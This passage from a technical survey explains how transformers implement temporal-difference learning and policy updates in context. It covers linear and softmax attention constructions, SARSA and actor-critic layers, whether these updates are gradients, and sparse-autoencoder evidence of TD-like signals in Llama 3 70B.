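The linear transformers described so far take one TD step per layer, so their depth limits how many steps they can take. They also leave out the softmax, which most language models use. Two 2026 papers led by Zixuan Xie each remove one of these restrictions. One keeps linear attention but runs a single layer repeatedly and writes each result into the context. The other, *Beyond Linear Attention*, keeps one step per layer and restores the softmax, which changes the update rule.

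### A weight vector in each generated token

A language model produces a chain of thought when it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can do more computation than its layers allow in one pass. Xie and colleagues study a chain of thought whose tokens are columns of numbers instead of words. Each generated column holds a weight vector w.

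The prompt has the same transition columns as the linear transformer's, with an added slot for weights at the bottom, which stays empty in those columns. One more column holds the starting weights, all zero, and a 1 in the reward row. For the shop's record, with a step size of 1, the prompt looks like this after two generated tokens:

| | Day → Night | Night → Day | Start | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
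| Current state's features | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Next state's features, times 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Reward row | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.95, −0.025 |

To produce a token, the layer computes an attention score between each transition and the latest weight column. The matrix Q has three nonzero blocks. One multiplies the two reward rows, one multiplies the next state's features by the weights, and one does the same for the current state's features with a minus sign. The score is therefore

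R × 1 + γ w·φ′ − w·φ,

which is the TD error. The matrix P copies α times the current state's features into the weight slot. Averaged over the n transitions, the layer's output is (α/n) Σ δᵢφᵢ, which is the batch TD step. The layer adds it to the latest column, and the sum becomes the next token. Older weight columns contribute nothing, because P reads only the feature rows and theirs are zero.

On this record, the layered network computed the same TD errors and implicitly followed the same sequence of weights w, but it stored only the TD errors explicitly, in its bottom row. The chain of thought instead contains the weights explicitly, and the TD errors appear only as attention scores. One layer that generates k tokens performs the same k updates as k layers with shared parameters, and a user can choose k after training. The tokens are ordinary batch TD iterates, so the symmetry test gives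 the same result as before.

### A bound on the MSPBE is not descent

Xie and colleagues prove that more tokens bring the weights close to the TD fixed point, and they measure closeness by the MSPBE, the loss that is zero exactly there. If the step size is small and the context is long enough, then with high probability

MSPBE after k tokens ≤ C × [(1 − αμ/2)ᵏ × MSPBE at the start + floor].

Here C is a constant and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A. The first term shrinks geometrically with the number of tokens. The floor depends on the context and, apart from logarithmic factors, is proportional to the number of features divided by n.

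The floor exists because the tokens converge to the fixed point of the recorded transitions, which differs a little from the chain's fixed point. In the earlier undiscounted example, state A leads to B or C with equal probability, and B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. If six of ten recorded episodes went to B, a network with one weight per state will settle on 0.6 for A instead of 0.5 however many tokens it generates, and only more data can correct this. Successive transitions also resemble each other, so they count in the proof as a smaller number of independent samples.

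The theorem's proof expands the squared distance between the weights and the fixed point, as in gradient splitting, and shows that this distance shrinks by a constant factor per token until the floor matters. It then converts the distance into MSPBE. Because the same distance can correspond to a small or a large MSPBE, depending on direction, the constant C has to cover the worst case. The proof therefore does not show that the chain of thought reduces the MSPBE at every step.

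A variant of the ring example from the discussion of gradient splitting shows the gap. Its three states have features (1, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), the rewards for leaving them are 1, 0.1 and 0, and γ is 0.9. The context is one full lap, so its transition frequencies are exact. The theorem allows step sizes up to 0.00023, so we can use 0.0002.

Starting from zero weights, the MSPBE rises from 0.337 to 0.373 over the first 320 tokens or so. It does not return to its starting value until about token 1,230. Every one of those tokens moves the weights closer to the fixed point. The bound still holds, because C is about 330 here when the frequencies are exact. (The theorem excludes strictly periodic chains such as this one, but the part of the proof that covers exact frequencies does not need that assumption.)

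As in the earlier example, the cause is state 2's large feature.

### Training the chain of thought

The experiment used Boyan's chains with ten states, three features and contexts of 30 transitions. Xie and colleagues trained one layer on 5,000 tasks, leaving all 200 entries of P and Q free and updating the parameters once per 16 generated tokens. They repeated the run with ten random seeds. On average across the seeds, the blocks in the construction grew and the other entries stayed small. All the runs together took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

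Two details of the set-up make this result less surprising. The prompt already has an empty slot for weights and a column with a 1 in the right place, so the network did not have to learn a format for its intermediate results. Training also stopped early once the network's estimates had stayed close to the batch TD solution for 300 tasks, so the stopping point was chosen for its agreement with TD, even though the parameter updates never used that solution. Xie and colleagues name linear attention and the small scale as limitations.

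### Softmax attention averages the TD errors

In *Beyond Linear Attention*, each column of the prompt describes one state of the record instead of a transition. It contains the state's features, the reward on leaving it, and two entries, initially zero, where the network stores its current estimate for the state and γ times its estimate for the next state. One attention head updates the first entry. A second head computes the same changes, multiplies them by γ, and shifts them one column to the left to update the second entry.

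Every column then contains what the network needs for a TD error. The layer multiplies the reward and the discounted next estimate by 1 and the current estimate by −1, and adds them up. The attention scores are the inner products of the states' features, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The estimate for state s changes by

v(s) ← v(s) + Σₖ Kₖ(s) δₖ,

where δₖ is the TD error of the k-th transition and Kₖ(s) is the weight that s gives it. The paper calls this rule weighted softmax TD.

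In linear TD, the coefficient on δₖ is α/n times the inner product itself. That coefficient can be negative, so a positive TD error at one state can lower the estimate for another. This can't happen with a single softmax, because each state's estimate changes by an average of the TD errors with positive weights.

In the shop, Day's features have an inner product of 1 with both states, so softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. Night's features have inner products of 1 with Day and 2 with itself, which give weights of 0.27 and 0.73. In the first layer, the TD error is 1 for Day and 0 for Night, so Day's estimate rises to 0.5 and Night's to 0.27. Linear TD with α = 1 would have raised both to 0.5.

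To analyse many layers, we can group the weights by state. Let M(s, s′) be the total weight that s gives to transitions leaving s′, and let P̂(s, s′) be the total weight that it gives to transitions arriving in s′. Each row of either matrix adds up to 1. Splitting every TD error into its three parts gives a reward term Mr, a next-state term γP̂v and a current-state term −Mv, so one layer computes

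v ← (I − M + γP̂)v + Mr.

P̂ differs from the chain's transition matrix, T. If the record contains each transition in proportion to its probability, P̂ equals MT, and the update becomes v ← v + M(r + γTv − v). The vector in parentheses contains the states' average TD errors, and M takes weighted combinations of them. If every state attends only to itself, M is the identity and the layer replaces each estimate with its TD target.

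### When the layers converge

The convergence proof in *Beyond Linear Attention* follows the largest error over all states. Suppose no estimate is off by more than E. After one layer, the error at s is a combination of the old errors, with coefficients from row s of I − M + γP̂. The diagonal entry of I − M contributes 1 − M(s, s). The other entries of that row contribute the same amount again, since the row of M adds up to 1. The entries of γP̂ contribute γ. The new error is therefore at most

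[2(1 − M(s, s)) + γ] × E.

The bracket is below 1 only if M(s, s) exceeds (1 + γ)/2. With γ = 0.9, each state's weight on itself must exceed 0.95.

If every state exceeds that threshold by at least c, the theorem bounds the largest error after L layers by (1 − c)ᴸ times the initial error, plus a floor that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The first term has no constant in front, so with exact frequencies the largest error falls at every layer. The network still doesn't follow the gradient of this error, because the error depends only on the worst state, while each layer changes all the estimates.

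At γ = 0.9, c must be less than 0.05, so the theorem guarantees that three layers remove at most about 14% of the error.

Ordinary features rarely meet the condition. A state that makes up half of the record needs a score with itself about 2.9 higher than its scores with other states. If it makes up 1% of the record, the gap must be about 7.5, because attention is split among so many other columns. One-hot features give a gap of 1, though training can widen it by scaling up the score matrix. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. In the shop, only half of Day's attention weight falls on Day itself, but the errors still shrink, by factors of 0.9 and 0.56 per layer.

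### The symmetry test for weighted softmax TD

The softmax rule has no weight vector w, so the symmetry test applies to the estimates v. With exact frequencies, the update changes v by Mr − M(I − γT)v. This change is the negative gradient of a loss in v only if M(I − γT) is symmetric.

We return to the one-way ring of three states, with γ = 0.9. Each state puts a weight m on itself and divides the remaining weight equally between the other two. One-hot features with the constructed parameters give m = 0.576. The table lists two mirrored entries of M(I − γT) and the bracket from the convergence proof.

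| Weight on itself | Entry (1, 2) | Entry (2, 1) | Bracket in the convergence proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 2.23 |
| 0.576 | −0.307 | 0.021 | 1.75 |
| 0.95 | −0.830 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.900 | 0 | 0.90 |

The entries match only when attention is uniform. In that case the estimates for all three states always change by the same amount, so the network cannot learn different values for states whose estimates start equal. As attention concentrates, the convergence guarantee improves and the update gets further from being a gradient.

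An update can also fail this test because of the coordinates used to write it. In the shop, weighted softmax TD has mirrored entries of 0.05 and −0.389, so it fails there too. But linear TD on the same record also fails when we write it in terms of the two estimates, with entries of 0.05 and −0.4, even though it descends a quadratic in terms of the two weights. In the ring, the choice of coordinates cannot explain the failure. Whenever a state's weight on itself differs from its weight on the others, two of the eigenvalues are complex (0.528 ± 0.284i for one-hot features), so the estimates rotate as they converge. Gradient descent on a quadratic cannot do this under any fixed measure of distance.

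### What the softmax network learned

Averaged over 300 random tasks, the value error of a 15-layer softmax network with hand-set parameters fell as its context grew. *Beyond Linear Attention* also tests whether training produces such parameters. It trains a three-layer network with shared weights on 3,000 Boyan's chains, using four features, contexts of ten transitions and five random seeds. The rewards are chosen so that the true values are linear in the features.

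The network had less to learn than its linear predecessors. The architecture fixed the shift that gives each column its successor's estimate, including the factor γ. A mask also stopped the layer from overwriting features or rewards and allowed only features to influence attention. This left 30 adjustable entries. Training still had to find the signs in the TD error and a score matrix that compares each feature with itself, and it found both. However, the published matrices come from the checkpoint that most resembled the construction, so they may not show where training ended.

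Attention became more concentrated during training, in the direction that the convergence theorem requires. The signs of the TD error began to appear only after the average weight that columns put on themselves had reached an intermediate level. The paper concludes that learning the TD update requires enough concentration. The order of these changes is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, since both quantities changed during training. The average also doesn't show whether the weight exceeds 0.95 for every state. The theorem also assumes that the context visits every state, which ten transitions can do only on a chain of ten states or fewer.

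In a second experiment, a looser mask let rewards and estimates also influence attention, and a similar pattern emerged. But those runs mixed in attention from each column to itself, whose share rose from 0.68 to 0.80, so the architecture produced much of the concentration.

Both papers pretrained their networks with TD, and neither repeated the Monte Carlo experiment of Wang, Chandra and Zhang, which showed that in-context TD in linear attention is not just a copy of the training rule. *Beyond Linear Attention* leaves two extensions to future work, a weaker contraction condition and agents that choose actions.

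Zhao and colleagues construct a layer with two softmax heads that reproduces ordinary TD, so softmax attention does not have to average TD errors. For each coefficient, one head's weight is slightly above a common baseline and the other's is below it by the same amount. Subtracting the two outputs cancels the baseline, and a large fixed factor scales up the difference. The resulting coefficients can be negative. The construction requires another part of the network to write the logarithms of the desired weights into the tokens, and Zhao and colleagues say that it is not evidence about what trained softmax models do.

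### Compressing the context

Both of Xie's networks keep the whole record in the prompt, and the chain of thought adds a column for every step. In their October 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues ask how much of this a network needs. For a task with 2,000 transitions, 24 states and 30 TD steps, they put the storage at 579 KiB for the chain of thought, 211 KiB for the softmax network and 2.5 KiB for their own compressed context.

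The saving comes from the structure of the iterates. With one estimate per state, a step size of 1 and a start at zero, the estimates after ℓ steps are

r + γTr + (γT)²r + … + (γT)^(ℓ−1) r,

where r and T are now averages over the record. Each step adds one more vector. If the vectors for all L steps span only k dimensions, k tokens are enough to reproduce every estimate at every step, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no smaller number works when a single linear map has to decode them all. On the three-state ring with equal rewards, every added vector is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so one token will do. If only state 1 pays a reward, the ring needs three tokens, whether the record covers three laps or a million.

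Fixed attention heads count the transitions, compute the averages and extract the k directions. Then a layer with the same kind of Q as the linear transformer runs TD on the compressed tokens.

Compression therefore lets the network produce the same sequence of estimates from fewer tokens without changing the update rule, so any conclusion about whether that sequence follows a gradient still holds. For states with general features, the rule is batch TD with the factor 1/n absorbed into the step size.

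The version with one estimate per state uses a slightly different rule, which divides each state's total TD error by the number of visits to that state. This can change the result of the symmetry test. Suppose three states lie in a line, where the middle state moves to either end with equal probability and the ends always return to the middle. The chain is reversible, so ordinary TD passes the test. After dividing by visits, the mirrored entries for an end and the middle are unequal, at −0.9 and −0.45. Weighting each state by its visits when measuring distance restores the symmetry. The difference comes from the rule and would exist without compression.

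With fewer than k tokens, the network cannot reproduce every step. Zhao and colleagues' best general method stores the estimates from a few selected steps and repeats the latest one until the next is due. With two tokens and γ = 0.9, the network outputs zero for the first three steps, then the fourth TD iterate until step 10, and the eleventh from then on. Each output is a TD iterate, but the changes between outputs are no longer TD steps. With fewer than 1/(1 − γ) tokens, the worst-case error falls only in inverse proportion to their number, and no other choice of tokens can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

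The compressing heads have hand-set parameters, but Zhao and colleagues also trained standard softmax transformers to compress the sequence of estimates, using two ways of reading the tokens out. With up to eight tokens, the trained networks beat the method of stored steps on typical tasks, but adding more tokens hardly helped. At 24 tokens, their errors relative to the size of the rewards were still 0.61 and 0.54, compared with 0.10 and 0.03 for the hand-built methods.

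## Learned algorithms that choose actions

The networks described so far estimate values under a fixed policy. An agent that learns to act must also improve its policy. The target may then contain a maximum over actions, and the policy also determines which data come next. Both changes make the update less likely to be the gradient of any function.

### Maximums and moving data

To compare actions, an agent needs action values. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The SARSA rule is TD(0) applied to action values. Its target is R + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning instead uses R + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions available in s′.

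Under a fixed policy, state-action pairs form a Markov chain, and SARSA is ordinary TD on that chain. The chain of pairs can be irreversible even when the chain of states is reversible. One example is the fair random walk on a ring of three states, with "forward" and "back" as the actions, γ = 0.9 and one weight per pair. The target for going forward from state 1 depends on the estimate for going forward from state 2, so the corresponding entry of A is −0.9 × 1/6 × 1/2 = −0.075. The mirrored entry is 0, because going forward from state 2 never leads to state 1. A is therefore not symmetric, so SARSA's mean update is not a gradient, although TD's mean update for the state values of the same walk is.

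The Q-learning update fails to be a gradient in more cases. Each target uses only the highest estimate in the next state, so no target depends on an action whose estimate is currently below the highest in its own state. That action's own target still depends on the best action in the next state. With one weight per state-action pair, the mean update is therefore not the gradient of any loss whenever the data include such an action and it does not end the episode.

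Deep Q-networks, which estimate action values with a neural network, avoid this temporarily by computing the maximum from an old copy of the network. In *Foveal vision reduces neural resources in agent-based game learning*, for example, the copy stays fixed for 1,000 steps at a time. Until the copy is refreshed, the network does gradient descent on an ordinary squared error, a frozen-target loss.

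When an agent chooses actions using its own estimates, changing its weights can also change how often it visits each state. A common policy is ε-greedy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it chooses at random. As long as the highest-valued action in each state stays the same, the visit frequencies do too, and SARSA's mean update is b − Aw as before. When a different action becomes the highest-valued in some state, the policy changes abruptly, and so do b and A.

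### One attention layer for SARSA and actor-critic

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends the linear-attention constructions from estimating values to improving policies. Its SARSA layer works like the chain-of-thought layer of Xie and colleagues, except that the prompt lists the features of state–action pairs instead of states. The layer adds the averaged SARSA step to the weights w in the last column.

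Xie's network then processes the same record again. In Liang and Lai's setup, a program uses the new weights to choose actions, records another 20 steps and builds a new prompt from them. The search for the best action therefore happens outside the transformer. A linear attention layer only multiplies and adds, so it could not compute an exact maximum.

Their other construction is an actor-critic method, which keeps separate weights for the policy and the value estimates. The critic estimates state values as w·φ(s), and the actor chooses actions with probabilities that depend on weights λ. Step i of the recorded stretch contributes to both, using the same TD error δ:

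w ← w + β δ φ(s)

λ ← λ + α γⁱ δ g(s, a).

Here g(s, a), the score function, is the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to λ. If the outcome is better than the critic's estimate, δ is positive and the action becomes more likely. The layer computes δ once, as an attention score, uses it for both the actor and critic updates, and averages each update over the stretch. The prompt supplies γⁱg(s, a) precomputed. When Liang and Lai supplied only the raw policy features, training no longer recovered the exact actor update.

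In general, neither update is the gradient of a loss. Liang and Lai test SARSA on tasks with random transition probabilities. The Markov chains over state-action pairs in these tasks are almost never reversible, so the mean SARSA update is not the gradient of any loss, even while the policy stays the same.

The combined actor-critic update is not the gradient of any loss, even in a task with a single decision. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the episode then ends. The actor has one weight λ, which sets the probability of the rewarded action to p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)), and the critic has one weight w. The critic's average step is β(p − w), which descends a squared error, and the actor's is αp(1 − p), which ascends the expected reward. If the two steps together formed a gradient, the critic's step would change with λ at the same rate as the actor's step changes with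 w. At p = ½, the critic's step changes with λ at a rate of 0.25β, but changing w has no effect on the actor's average step.

To train the transformer, Liang and Lai compute the exact SARSA or actor-critic result for each prompt and minimise the squared distance between the transformer's output and that result. Pretraining therefore minimises a loss, but the network at the minimum carries out an update that is not the gradient of any loss. They prove that this training converges exponentially fast to the constructed parameters, up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the output. The proof requires sufficiently varied training data and initial parameters close to the solution.

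In the experiments, the parameters started from small random values, except for several blocks set to zero. After training on 5,000 random decision processes with nine states and four actions, the learned blocks had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the construction. Two-head attention with a ReLU nonlinearity also matched the teacher, but single-head softmax attention did not.

Liang and Lai then froze the transformer and let it update policies on 100 new decision processes. Its returns stayed close to the teacher's and approached the best possible. The remaining gap is more likely due to noisy or unfinished learning than to the limits of linear value estimates, which is the explanation they give. The SARSA experiment uses 36 random features for 36 state–action pairs, which is enough to represent any action values. On a cliff-walking task unlike its training tasks, the same frozen transformer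 matched its teacher to two decimal places and found the shortest safe path. So a single layer can learn a policy-improvement rule from a teacher, but these experiments do not show that the rule would emerge without one.

### A policy gradient that is not a gradient

The actor's step comes from the policy gradient theorem, which gives the slope of the expected discounted return J with respect to the policy's weights θ:

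∇J(θ) = average over episodes of Σₜ γᵗ g(sₜ, aₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ).

Most implementations leave out the factor γᵗ, though they keep the discounting inside Q. With γ = 0.99, that factor would multiply the contribution of step 500 by less than 0.01. Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the direction without the factor, F(θ), is in general not the gradient of any objective.

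Their proof first rewrites F as a weighted sum of value gradients:

F(θ) = Σₛ d(s) ∇V(s),

where V(s) is the value of state s under the current policy. The weight d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to s. If d were constant, F would be the gradient of Σ d(s)V(s). But the policy determines where the agent goes, so d depends on θ, and F leaves out the derivative of d. TD has a similar omission, because it leaves out the derivative of its target.

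Two decisions are enough for a counterexample. In state 1, the agent either moves on to state 2 or ends the episode. In state 2, it either collects a reward of 1 or gets nothing, and the episode ends. The probabilities of the better choices are σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂), where σ is the sigmoid function and σ′ its slope. The two components of F are then

F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)

F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂).

F₁ contains γ because the reward is one step away from state 1, while F₂ does not because the reward in state 2 is immediate. The slope of F₁ with respect to θ₂ is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and the slope of F₂ with respect to θ₁ is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). With γ = 0.9 and both weights at zero, these slopes are 0.05625 and 0.0625. They differ at every setting of the weights if γ is below 1, so F is not the gradient of any function. Multiplying F₂ by the missing γ makes both components slopes of the discounted return, γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂).

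In this example, F still leads to a good policy, since both of its components have the same signs as those of the true gradient. In another example from the paper, F leads to a bad policy. Every episode visits state 1 and then state 2, and a single weight sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B in both states. In state 1, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. In state 2, A gives −2 followed by a final reward of 100, and B gives 2 followed by a final reward of −100. Always choosing A is best, both for the total reward and for an agent with γ = 0, which counts only the first reward.

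With γ = 0, the true gradient is 2p(1 − p), which favours A. F also includes a term from state 2, where A looks worse by 4 because the final reward doesn't count. This term is −4p(1 − p), so F is −2p(1 − p). Following F therefore moves the policy towards always choosing B, which gives the lowest possible return, whether we count only the first reward (−1) or the total (−99).

Because there is only one weight, F is the gradient of an objective in this example. That objective is −2p, which is largest when the agent never chooses A. TD had a similar failure on the spiral of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Nota and Thomas ask whether F has a guarantee comparable to the one for linear TD(0) on on-policy data, and this example rules out even a very weak one.

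They also reviewed the papers behind eight popular algorithms. All eight algorithms omit the outer discount, but only one of the papers acknowledges this, and two make false claims about the gradient. The theorem assumes exact action values and data from the current policy, so it doesn't fully cover all of these algorithms. Some reuse old data or precondition the step. Others, such as PPO, temporarily keep the data fixed and follow the true gradient of a substitute loss, as with a frozen target. F can also be a gradient in particular problems, such as those with one-step episodes. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats F as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return.

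Liang and Lai's actor update keeps the factor γⁱ but counts i from the start of each 20-step stretch. If each stretch begins where the last one ended, as in their SARSA procedure, the factor returns to 1 every 20 steps. With an accurate critic, the average update then points along a sum of the states' value gradients, each weighted by how often stretches begin in that state. The policy affects these frequencies, but the update omits their derivative, as F does. Keeping the discount within each stretch is therefore not enough to make the actor's long-run update a gradient.

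### How much the training target dictates

Liang and Lai's training target specifies the result of every update. Other methods specify less, so training determines more of the in-context rule.

Algorithm distillation uses only the actions of an existing algorithm. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin and colleagues run a reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks until it has learned each one, and save the whole history, including early mistakes. They train a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far. On a new task, the transformer starts with an empty context and fills it with its own experience.

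*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) repeats the usual argument for this method, that a network can predict the actions correctly only if it approximates how the source algorithm improves its policy. If Q-learning produced the histories, the behaviour of a network that predicts the actions well must improve at about the same rate as Q-learning's, but the network need not store action values or compute TD errors. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that a network estimating values could match TD's final output while its intermediate estimates were far off.

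*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), by Lin, Bai and Mei, analyses this kind of supervised pretraining and constructs transformers that run several known algorithms. LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated reward and picks the option with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a random model that is plausible given the data and acts as if it were true. UCB-VI uses a similar bonus to LinUCB's in problems with many states. None of these algorithms is TD. LinUCB estimates rewards by ridge regression, so that part of the network's computation minimises a known loss. The loss a network minimises in context therefore depends partly on which algorithm the researchers trained it to imitate.

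Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a decision-pretrained transformer to predict the best action in a query state from a record of experience. The training target is only the action, not an algorithm to imitate, so researchers have to look inside the network to learn how it chooses. Lee and colleagues prove that the transformer can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its pretraining data.

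### Trained agents that do not run TD

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained three-layer transformers to predict the best action and examined how they compute it. In one family of tasks, the reward is in an unknown cell of a 25-cell grid. In the other, it is at a dead end of a tree-shaped maze with up to 127 places (junctions and dead ends). The context is a record of mostly random exploration, with one token per transition. Every task gives its places new random codes, so the transformers cannot recognise them from training.

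In the grid, the transformer performed almost as well as possible after a single encounter with the reward. Q-learning agents trained to convergence on the same record did worse in both families. In the mazes, a Q-learning table did especially badly when it started from places visited only after the last reward, because the record contains no route from them to the reward. The transformer seems to have learned that moves can be undone. In the grid, when the record contained only a roundabout route, the transformer took the shortest route in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

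An agent that acts on values must represent them somewhere, so Fang and Rajan tried to read the current state's value from the network's activations with linear decoders. This worked well in the grid, but it worked better when they based value on the straight-line distance to the reward instead of the number of moves. The agent cannot move diagonally, so straight-line distance does not reflect the moves available to it. They conclude that the decoder was detecting the state's location in space. In the mazes, the decoder was reliable only within two or three moves of the reward, although a route can be 12 moves long.

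Next they tested whether the network plans by tracing a route from the current state to the goal before acting. They stopped the query token from attending to transitions at particular places along the route. Blocking attention to the middle of the route made no difference in either family. In the grid, blocking attention to transitions near the current state or the goal hurt performance, but only in the second layer.

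Further tests suggest that the network uses a different method for each family. In the grid, it appears to place all the cells on an internal map, compute the angle from the current cell to the goal, and move in that direction. Both position and angle can be decoded from the network's activations at the second layer.

In the mazes, only the six junctions between the root and the reward require a turn into a branch. Everywhere else, the best move is back towards the root, which is also the network's default. The network appears to mark the transitions on the path from the root to the reward. In the last layer, it is enough for the query token to attend to marked transitions that involve the current state. If it can attend only to unmarked ones, performance drops.

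The marks can be decoded first near the reward and far from it, and later in between. Fang and Rajan think the marks spread outwards from the reward as transition tokens exchange information. TD also carries information backwards from rewards, but a mark only records whether a transition is on the path, not how much reward will follow. They did not find an implicit set of weights w in either family that successive layers improve by a common rule, so there is no update to apply the symmetry test to.

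The experiment provides limited evidence about TD for two reasons. The decoders were used to test for values under the best policy, while plain TD on the record would estimate values under the exploration policy. The network was also too shallow for TD to work. At one TD step per layer, three layers carry information about a reward back by only three moves, which is about as far as the value signal in the mazes extended. Fang and Rajan also tried six layers and again found that the transitions near the current state and the goal mattered most, but even six steps would not cover a 12-move route. Their results show that a network trained to act can learn a method other than TD, but not that it would do so with enough layers for TD.

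### A learned rule with changing targets

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a neural network that acts as a learning rule. It changes the parameters of other agents instead of estimates inside its own forward pass. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) explains that this network, or "teacher", reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for its action probabilities and predictions. The agent's parameters change to bring its outputs closer to these targets, and the teacher then computes new targets from the new outputs. Each step can therefore reduce the distance to the current targets without lowering any fixed loss, as in TD. Meta-training adjusts the teacher so that agents earn more reward, and no one specifies what the predictions should mean. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*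 (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) found that, with an earlier rule of this kind, the predictions came to encode values and the rule learned to bootstrap. DiscoRL's predictions also capture other upcoming events, such as large rewards and changes in how random the policy will be. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks. When Gaspard used the released version to train small new agents on six games, it outscored a deep Q-network on two of them.

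## TD-like signals in Llama 3 70B

The transformers described so far were trained on reinforcement-learning tasks or on records of agents solving them. Llama 3 70B, a large language model that Meta released in 2024, was instead trained mostly on ordinary text, to predict the next token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) searched for TD learning in this model. They gave it three tasks as text, kept its parameters fixed, and looked in its activations for numbers that rise and fall with TD errors.

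"Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models" found signals resembling TD errors inside Llama 3 70B in every task it tested. Disrupting these signals made Llama perform worse. The paper concludes that language models implement TD learning to solve these problems in context. But several learning rules use TD errors, and some of those rules follow the gradient of a loss, so the signals alone do not establish which update rule Llama uses.

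### Sparse autoencoders

Llama has 80 layers. Each token has a vector of 8,192 numbers, called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. One number in this vector often helps represent several unrelated things, so a TD error may not show up in any single number.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features. Its first layer converts the vector into a list of feature activations and sets the negative ones to zero. Its second layer rebuilds an approximation of the original vector from that list. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total activation. The penalty keeps most features at zero.

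Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for every block and every task. Each had at least 8,192 features but used only a few dozen. They correlated each feature with the TD errors of a simulated learner. To test whether a feature mattered, they set it to zero, rebuilt the vector, and ran the rest of Llama on the result.

### Two choices and a delayed reward

In the two-step task, Llama picks Left or Right and moves to a state called Apple or Orange, which gives no points. It then picks Left or Right again, receives points, and the episode ends. Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes, with random actions in the first seven. Llama scored above chance and often found the best policy. The smaller Llama 3 8B stayed near chance.

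The researchers fitted three models to Llama's choices and scored each by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the actions Llama took. Q-learning scored 2,729. A short-sighted learner (Q-learning with γ = 0) scored 2,864. A model that repeats frequent past actions scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

The first choice never gives an immediate reward, so the short-sighted learner values both actions there equally. At the second choice, both learners move their estimates towards the same reward. Q-learning's advantage should therefore come mainly from the first choice, the only place in this task where bootstrapping matters. The advantage is statistically clear (p = 0.001) but small. If all of it comes from first choices, Q-learning gave Llama's actions there a probability roughly 5% higher on average, for example 0.63 instead of 0.60.

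The autoencoders for this task trained on 18,000 vectors, recorded at the word "pick" just before each choice. Some came from runs in which the rewards or transitions changed halfway through, which makes TD errors jump. The best match was a feature in block 34, which had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error and so shared about a third of its variance. The feature also jumped after the halfway changes, so it was not merely fading as the prompt grew longer.

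The TD error in this comparison is an average over the last four transitions (two episodes). Demircan and colleagues chose four because that number fitted both the behaviour and the activations well. In the other two tasks they averaged over the whole history, which gives a smoother curve. The correlations therefore do not show that Llama computes a separate error for each transition.

Switching off the block 34 feature lowered Llama's returns and made its choices less like those of a Q-learner. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block did not make the choices less like those of a Q-learner. This control rules out damage from the rebuilding step, but a feature with a very low correlation may have little effect on anything. Multiplying the TD-like feature by −10 weakened the correlations with Q-values and TD errors in later blocks, but such a large change could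 also disrupt unrelated computations.

### Predicting another learner

For the second task, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to reach a fixed goal in a 5×5 grid, with a reward of +1 at the goal and −1 for every other step. Llama was given a record of an agent's positions, moves and rewards, and had to predict that agent's next move.

Llama's predictions improved as the record grew, but were worse when the same moves came with random rewards. The random rewards might just have been a distraction, so the researchers also tried leaving the rewards out. This made no difference while the agents were exploring but hurt the predictions later. Swapping the signs of the rewards had a smaller effect, perhaps because the goal was still the only place with a different reward.

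In most blocks, the features matched the agent's own TD errors better than they matched those of a short-sighted learner or a learner given random rewards. Switching off four features from block 40 onwards, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error, made Llama's predictions much worse. Switching off the least correlated features in the same blocks barely affected the predictions.

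A reviewer suggested a simpler explanation, that Llama looks up what the agent did in its most rewarding episode. This look-up model and Q-learning make very similar predictions in the 5×5 grid, so Demircan and colleagues added a 7×7 grid with a new starting point in every episode. The look-up model performed at around chance there, but Llama could still predict the agent's moves. Q-learning also fitted Llama's choices better than the look-up model in the two-step task.

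This rules out one alternative, but a planner that builds a map of the grid could also handle new starting points, as Fang and Rajan's transformers seem to do. The TD errors in this task are also those of the Q-learning agent whose moves the model predicts. Tracking the agent's estimates would help a model predict those moves, even if it would use another method to choose its own.

### A graph without rewards

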